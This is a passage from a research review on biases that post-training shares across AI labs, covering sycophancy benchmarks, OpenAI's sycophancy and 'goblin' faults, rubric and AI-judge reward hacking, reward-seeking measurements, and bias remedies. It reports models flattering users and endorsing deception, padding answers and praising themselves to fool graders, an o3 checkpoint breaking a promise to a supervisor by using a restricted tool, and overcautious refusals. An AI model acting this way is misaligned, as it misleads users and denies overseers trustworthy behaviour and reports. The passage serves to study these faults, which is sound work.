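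*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, covered eleven models, adding ones from Alibaba and DeepSeek. On average, the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They excused 51% of the Reddit writers whom readers had blamed, and endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as deception. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, with no trend over time.

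The newest models still vary widely. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. The failure rates across 390 scenarios included:

| Model | Developer | Sycophancy failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 42.3% |
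| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 64.4% |

Five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. These rates would overstate sycophancy in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke it. They also built two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. This may have made DeepSeek look worse than the other models.

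A model's sycophancy rank depends partly on the test. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT, but it was the most sycophantic in an earlier test of whether models give in to factual objections, where GPT-4o was the least. Biases toward protecting people's feelings and toward accepting their factual claims may have different causes.

Some of the difference also arises after training. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same Reddit dilemmas to four models through the companies' chat apps and through their APIs, the interfaces developers use. In one test, they gave the model each conflict once from each side and counted how often it excused both people.

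| Model | Excuses both sides, API | Excuses both sides, app | Accepts framing, API | Accepts framing, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

DeepSeek's model excused both sides about seven times as often as Google's through the API, but about twice as often in the apps. Hidden instructions and other product features could explain the change, though Klem and Peters couldn't identify which. The framing figures are less certain because they rely on GPT-4o's labels, which often differed from those of two human annotators. Counting excused pairs requires no judge, but the count doesn't show whether a model sides with whoever is speaking or rarely blames anyone.

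Instructions alone can have a large effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. The instruction also made the models ignore or misrepresent users' feelings more often. A lab can therefore have a biased reward model and a fairly unbiased product, or the reverse, and outsiders can't tell which by testing the product.

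The bias has the same direction across the labs but varies in size. Shared human tastes, training on outputs from one another's models, and similar pretraining text could all explain the direction. The size seems to depend more on each lab's own choices.

### Two faults at OpenAI

OpenAI has explained what caused two faults in its models, and these cases are useful for testing whether labs go wrong for shared reasons. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A trial with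 a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

Users may be especially likely to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people judge answers less accurately when they wrote the prompt themselves, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher, and were more willing to use it again, than people who talked to a less agreeable one. Any lab that trained on such ratings would have the same incentive to make its models agreeable.

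Milder sycophancy was common in other labs' models at the time. ELEPHANT found similar levels of social sycophancy in GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral models within weeks of the withdrawal, though it tested GPT-4o through the API rather than in ChatGPT. The case therefore supports a shared bias toward agreement as part of the explanation, but the problem suddenly became severe in April because OpenAI had changed how much each reward counted.

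OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the second and much stranger fault, its models' habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nerdy, a personality that users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other answer.

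The reward OpenAI designed for the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using that personality, but mentions of the creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate in other answers. Reusing the model's outputs as SFT examples could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

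The overuse of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models shows that a small bias in one reward can reach a released model and outlast the feature that introduced it. This isn't evidence of a cause shared between labs, because the reward was OpenAI's own, but other labs' models could still have acquired the habit by training on OpenAI's outputs. The word is a good marker for this because it is unusual, so two labs' models are unlikely to start overusing it independently. OpenAI reports counts only for its own models, so checking whether the habit spread would require counting the word in the outputs of other labs' models from before and after GPT-5.1.

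### Similar answers from different labs

Models from different labs also give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71% to 82% between models, based on numerical representations of the text. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests, used as the baseline, scored only 10% to 20%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still exceeded 80% similarity. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But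 neither study isolates the effect of post-training, because both compare finished models, which may be alike because of their pretraining text, their synthetic data or their preference training. Both also lack a matched set of human answers to show how much variety to expect. A better test would measure how similar the labs' base models are, then check whether they become more similar after post-training.

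## What shared faults can verifiable rewards, rubrics and AI judges introduce?

Program checks remove raters' preference for long or flattering answers from the reward, but only on tasks with a checkable answer. On other tasks, labs use rubrics and AI judges, which have their own shared faults. Several groups that trained models on rubrics got longer answers, and AI judges from several labs accepted answers with no content. In one OpenAI training run, the model became more inclined to side with its grader, though a small replication on Olmo 3 did not find this effect.

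### What a program check ignores

A program check gives every correct solution the same reward, however long or flattering it is. The reward gap between two correct solutions is therefore zero, compared with 0.405 in the earlier example, where raters preferred longer answers. Training then leaves their relative odds unchanged under the RLHF formula, for any β.

This works best for mathematics with known results, proofs that a computer can check step by step, and instructions with exact constraints. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has improved language models most where such a checker exists.

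But even a correct check can spread a trait that it ignores. Suppose half of a model's solutions use numbered steps, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If training makes each solution more common in proportion to its reward, the share with numbered steps rises from 50% to 60%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this selection effect:

> change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait and the reward / average reward

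Here the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the trait gains 10 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation by training a model with GRPO on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The equation accurately accounted for changes in the model's internal features over 20 updates. The features levelled off early, while accuracy kept rising.

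If the same traits accompany correct answers in several labs' base models, program checks could make those traits more common in each lab's models. Some would be useful, such as checking one's work, but others might not be, such as siding with users' opinions. Olmo 3 sided with users more often after its reinforcement learning stage, but an AI judge scored the chat answers in that stage, so program checks may not have caused the change.

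### Wrong and incomplete tests

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, partly because some of its tests rejected working solutions. People had already screened the problems for such faults. Labs also use this kind of test to reward models during training, where a faulty test affects what the model learns as well as its score.

Mathematics checkers make mistakes too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule-based checker math-verify on VerifyBench, a benchmark that includes answers in words as well as numbers and formulas. The checker was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

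A checker that is too strict can give a model an arbitrary habit. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. Two give the correct answer as a decimal, two give it as a fraction, and four are wrong. If the checker accepts only decimals, GRPO reinforces the decimal solutions and penalizes the correct fractions as much as the wrong answers. Every lab that used this checker would train its model to avoid fractions. A test that is too loose rewards incorrect code that handles the tested cases but fails on others.

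A rule can also cause problems even when it measures the right thing exactly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty that shortened a model's answers but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Rubrics that reward more content

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions that no program can grade. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

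*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), a Scale AI study, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a public rubric collection called RubricHub. The study also classified 12,956 criteria. Those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

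A rubric like this can give a higher reward to a worse answer. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular facts and one for making no false statements. Adding a paragraph with two missing facts and one false claim gains 0.2 and loses at most 0.1, so the reward rises. Further false claims don't lower the reward, because the answer has already failed the criterion on false statements.

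In the medical run with the better of two judges, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

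The second comparison wasn't neutral, because its instructions told the judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. The evidence linking the rubrics to length is also only correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for content tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), while meeting the criteria against errors was almost unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the cause directly by training a model on rebalanced rubrics.

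Other groups have also seen answers grow longer, to four times their original length in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that Viswanathan and colleagues noticed wordy introductions when training on checklists and added criteria against excessive or off-topic content.

A shared dataset can't easily explain all of this. Even in HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics were written by physicians, criteria that check for the presence of content carried 76.1% of the weight. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can be misleading or bloated, so labs that write their rubrics separately are likely to end up with the same imbalance. A lab could replace all its raters and still get longer answers, even if nobody involved likes long answers.

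### Judges that accept empty answers

Judges can also fail when they are given the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had started writing answers of fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

They then gave judges ten responses that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, along with the question and the reference answer. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses.

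| Judge | Average over five benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 83.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 87.6% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 21.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 4.7% | 28.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |

Judges from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic all had the weakness, but to very different degrees. The two Qwen models differed more from each other than GPT-4o did from Claude. GPT-4o was fooled more often on school problems and Claude on competition problems, so a policy trained against GPT-4o wouldn't necessarily learn a trick that works on Claude, or vice versa. Zhao and colleagues reduced a judge's average error rate to 0.1% by adding 20,000 examples of empty answers to its training data.

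Subtler mistakes are harder to remove. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by a judge during training that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run, so the policy was increasingly learning to exploit the judge's errors. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

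The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They treated a partly met requirement as fully met, credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Mahmoud and colleagues think these are basic limits of rubric checking. But OpenAI made both judges and the models that sorted the mistakes into types, so other companies' judges might show a different pattern.

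Some models learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes rubric judges that gave answers credit for claiming to be correct. Scores fell when the researchers told the judge to quote supporting text and not to give credit for such claims alone. Mahmoud and colleagues cite similar behavior in work by He and colleagues, whose models wrote long self-evaluations that misled the judge.

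A lenient judge also gives other biases more influence. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Those answers have the same rubric score, so any other part of the reward, such as a length penalty, determines which of them training favors.

### Learning to side with the grader

A model that trains under many graders could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general fault than padding or self-praise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly as its developer intends whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

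The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, got around this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders favor one style of Python code and users favor another. The documents for the second copy swapped the two preferences. The researchers then measured

> grader gap = how often the model uses style A when it believes the grader prefers A − how often it uses A when it believes the grader prefers B

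A positive gap means the model sides with the grader over the users. Other versions of the documents replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set the other authorities against each other, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

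The largest reported shift was in honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

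The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before seeing any of the documents, so most of its gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. The o3 that OpenAI released differs from these checkpoints, and safety training may have changed the behavior.

Evidence from other labs' models is thinner. In OpenAI's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the grader gap of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after Redwood Research deliberately trained it to cheat on tests. The gap changed far less in a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with similar training. According to the same account, Anthropic detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, but a model can be aware of a grader without favoring what the grader rewards.

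Olmo 3 offers the best check on whether the effect is general, because Ai2 published checkpoints from before and after verifiable-reward RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on these checkpoints and did not replicate the effect. Both results could be right, since OpenAI's run may have been larger or more varied than Ai2's. But the Olmo result counts against the idea that any training on program checks makes a model seek reward.

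### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect reward-seeking at other labs. The paper, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had earlier proposed a similar hypothesis based on a toy model.

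Suppose, for example, that training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update raises the odds of a successful strategy by 1%. Suppose also that reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick that works in only one environment. Each trick becomes more likely only through updates in its own environment, while reward-seeking becomes more likely with every update.

| Environments | Updates that favor each trick | Trick's odds multiplied by | Reward-seeking's odds multiplied by | Reward-seeking compared with each trick at the end |
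|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,959 | 20,959 | 1,000 times rarer |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 20,959 | About 8 times as common |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 20,959 | About 19 times as common |

The example assumes that a reward-seeking model always guesses correctly what the grader wants. It also overlooks that doing the task properly works in every environment too, and benefits just as much from variety. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader is wrong and honest work scores lower. If the prediction is right, varied training is riskiest when many of the environments have faulty graders.

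Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. That supports its account of how traits spread, but doesn't establish that reward-seeking will grow at every lab. OpenAI measured a single run as training time increased, so its finding can't separate the effect of more varied environments from that of more training. A direct test would train some copies of a model on few environments and others on many, with the same amount of computing, and then measure the grader gap in each.

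### Algorithm, grader or environment?

A shared grader or environment probably matters more than a shared algorithm. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same base model and GRPO settings in all four of their main runs, and in each subject they compared two judges using the same rubrics. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

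Clay and colleagues also kept the algorithm fixed, and found that the result depended on the base model, the reward and the prompts. Neither study therefore measured how much the algorithm contributes. GRPO's length flaw shows that an algorithm can introduce a bias, but labs can remove that one with a small change to the formula.

An environment contains both the tasks and the grader, so labs that buy the same environment from a vendor also get the same faulty tests, and their models can learn the same shortcuts. A shared AI judge could spread its errors over a wider range of tasks, but labs don't all use the same judge, and DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers. A weakness that most judges have is therefore more likely to reach every lab than a quirk of one judge.

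Reward-seeking would make the choice of grader matter even more. Two labs' models could each learn to look for what its grader rewards and still behave quite differently if one grader favored thoroughness and the other brevity. The models would share a visible bias only if their graders had the same fault.

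## Do the usual remedies remove the shared biases?

The usual remedies reduce some shared biases but can introduce new ones that standard tests miss. Researchers can edit a reward model so that it stops penalizing hedged answers, but the same method can't remove its bias toward agreeing with users without also removing useful agreement. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers but made it overconfident and less accurate. Hiring more varied raters or using more vendors doesn't remove the preferences most people share, and can make different labs' models more alike.

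### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and its last layer converts that list into a score. *One Bias After Another* describes a way to find the direction in this activity that tracks a bias, and to subtract it. For hedging, the researchers gave a reward model the same answers with and without an opening phrase that expressed doubt. They averaged the activity for each group and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is the direction p. They then corrected the activity h for every new answer:

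> corrected h = h − α · (p · h) · p

The product p · h measures how far the activity points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Suppose the activity had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the hedging direction was (1, 0). With α = 1, the corrected activity would be (0, 4), and the last layer would score the answer without the hedging component. The method requires no retraining, and for most benchmarks the researchers used only 500 examples to find each direction.

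The table shows results for the five public reward models discussed earlier. The first two result columns give figures before and after the correction, and the last three give the correlation between stated confidence and correctness.

| Reward model | Picks the padded correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence, α = 0.5 | Confidence, α = 1 |
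|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

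For the confidence test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would give the high-confidence version the highest score only on questions where it could identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions in full raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model. It cut the correlation by more than half for both Llama-based models, which did better with α = 0.5, so a lab can't simply copy another lab's setting.

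The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. The five models' average score on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. On the BigBench questions, Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model sided with a mistaken user 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, the rate at which it accepted the suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With Ai2's model on school mathematics, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The researchers conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the model's activity, so subtracting it also removes some of those signals.

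### A length penalty with a side effect

Labs can also leave the reward model alone and add a penalty to its score. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. Skywork's Llama-based reward model supplied the score, and the full reward was

> reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, for example, an answer loses 4 points for 50 extra tokens. The researchers trained every model for 600 steps, using three values of λ and four random seeds per value.

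| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty widened the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open questions from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points and higher confidence for only 4. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of this happened without the penalty, so GRPO alone wasn't the cause. A lab that checked only answer length, which fell by a sixth, and multiple-choice accuracy, which didn't change, would have considered the penalty a success.

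Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where correcting one bias makes training exploit another. They reason that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already score confident answers higher. That would explain why the model became more confident, but less clearly why it also got more answers wrong. They didn't directly test whether the model had come to rely more on sounding confident. They also used only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the true accuracy with the strongest penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%.

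### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a correction for length bias by scoring a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward model and checking that length no longer predicts the score. But training moves the policy toward new answers, and the correction's side effects depend on which other traits correlate with length in the policy's own writing.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality. If these traits follow a normal distribution, removing length from the reward changes the average of each other trait by

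> change = −(covariance of length and the trait in the starting model's answers) / β

Suppose β is 1. If longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5 between length and quality, removing the reward for length lowers average quality by 0.5. If the covariance is −0.5, removing the reward raises average quality by 0.5. Removing it also makes the model more confident if confident answers tend to be shorter.

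The fixed collection doesn't contain these covariances, because other models wrote its answers. The same test result could therefore come from a real improvement, a new bias or a loss of quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. Testing on the starting model's own answers can help, since researchers can reweight them to predict the effect of training. But the prediction is unreliable if training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

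A test for length bias can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts, because a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied a length correction published by Huang and colleagues to the same five reward models. Across answers to many different prompts, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correction also lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% when Ai2's reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem.

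### Thirty published remedies

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward-model biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another:

- Five had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting. For two of them, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported better answers from the resulting policy, but didn't check enough other traits to rule out a new bias.
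- Thirteen didn't measure the correction's own effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

The five methods include the one from *One Bias After Another*, which three of the same researchers had helped develop. That method improved the choice of chat answers with four of the five reward models. The exception was Ai2's model, whose corrected version picked answers that won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original version's picks.

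Many of the other 25 remedies may have worked, but that is hard to prove because nobody can check every trait. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two unrelated starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Even a good result would rule out only the side effects that the researchers measured.

### Could one standard fix give several labs the same new bias?

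If several labs adopted the same length penalty, their models might all become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues didn't compare labs, so this is an inference, and it depends on whether length correlates with the same traits in each lab's models.

There is some evidence that a length penalty could favor answers that endorse the user's behavior. One study examined how eight models from Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered Reddit users whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. Six of the eight models showed this pattern, so a length penalty could have this effect at several labs. In the GRPO experiment, however, a length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer.

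The same kind of penalty can also have different side effects. Miao and colleagues tested one with other language models and another reward model, and found overcautious refusals. Labs that share a starting model or reward model as well as the fix are probably the most likely to get the same new bias.

### Do more varied raters help?

A lab could instead change the preference data, starting with who supplies it. PRISM recruited 1,500 people to vary the raters, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. But Movva and colleagues found that raters in both datasets, like other groups, favored structured formatting and direct answers. Varied raters can therefore offset the habits of one group without removing a preference that most groups have.

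Varied raters also need varied answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three answers to express different values, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's usual answer.

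The researchers placed people's choices on two scales from research on global values. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The researchers used GPT-4o to place the models' answers on the same scales. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of all 21 models leaned toward reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

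The comparison may exaggerate the mismatch, because people chose from prepared answers while the models wrote freely. Someone who picks a religious answer from a list might not notice if a freely written answer left religion out. The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The study doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training, since it tested finished models.

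The similarity still limits what a lab can learn from its raters. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

They then tested whether the extra variety helped training. They had GPT-4o act as a rater who always preferred one end of a scale, choosing between answers to PRISM's prompts, and trained Llama models on its choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO. When the answers were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 models, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time, so they had learned little. When the answers came from a single model and were deliberately varied, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Answers from many labs' models thus provided less useful variety than deliberately varied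 answers from one model.

Training on varied raters and answers can still produce a uniform model, because RLHF can turn a majority preference into a near-certainty. If 70% of raters prefer a secular reply to a grieving user and 30% prefer a religious one, the trained model may almost never write the religious reply. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends recruiting raters by quota and publishing each person's choices instead of one combined label. Developers could then train reward models that represent disagreement, or adapt answers to different users.

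### Would using several vendors help?

Using several vendors can reduce biases that come from how one vendor manages its raters, but it can also make labs more alike. Suppose people in general choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. One vendor's raters do so 66% of the time because reviewers there send back short work, and another's do so 54% of the time. If two labs each use a different one of these vendors, their data differs by 12 points. If both labs split their orders equally between the two vendors, both get 60%, because the vendors' own biases cancel out and the common preference remains.

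A varied group of raters can also come from a single vendor. Zhang and colleagues hired all their raters through a data-labeling platform, so people in five countries may have worked under similar rules. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading labs have diversified. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found major developers almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

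### Relabeling and written principles

A lab can also correct the labels it already has. Movva and colleagues relabeled Arena votes that favored harmful answers and reported a 37% gain in safety with no loss in general performance. They measured this on RewardBench 2, which uses a fixed set of answers, so the test can't rule out a new bias after training. Relabeling lowers the bias it targets, but if labs all used the same model to relabel their data, they would also share that model's mistakes.

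AI feedback under a lab's own written principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional method, offers a better chance of lowering a bias while keeping labs' models different. A lab can instruct the AI judge to ignore length or to favor answers that correct a mistaken user, and it can choose its own principles on questions of value. But the judge may not follow them reliably. GPT-4-Turbo favored longer answers slightly more than human experts did, and leading labs' chatbots make many of the same errors when used as judges. If two labs have different principles but their judges share a weakness, their models could still end up with the same bias.

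Lowering a bias and keeping labs different are therefore separate aims, and a lab may have to choose between them. For a clear fault, such as agreeing with a false claim, it is better for all models to be right than wrong in different ways, so sharing a well-tested fix makes sense, as when TRL changed its default to remove GRPO's length bias. On religion, politics or how to comfort someone, there may be no single right answer, and separate principles and different raters would preserve more choice for users. Sharing is riskiest when nobody has checked a fix for side effects, because every lab that adopts it could get the same new fault.
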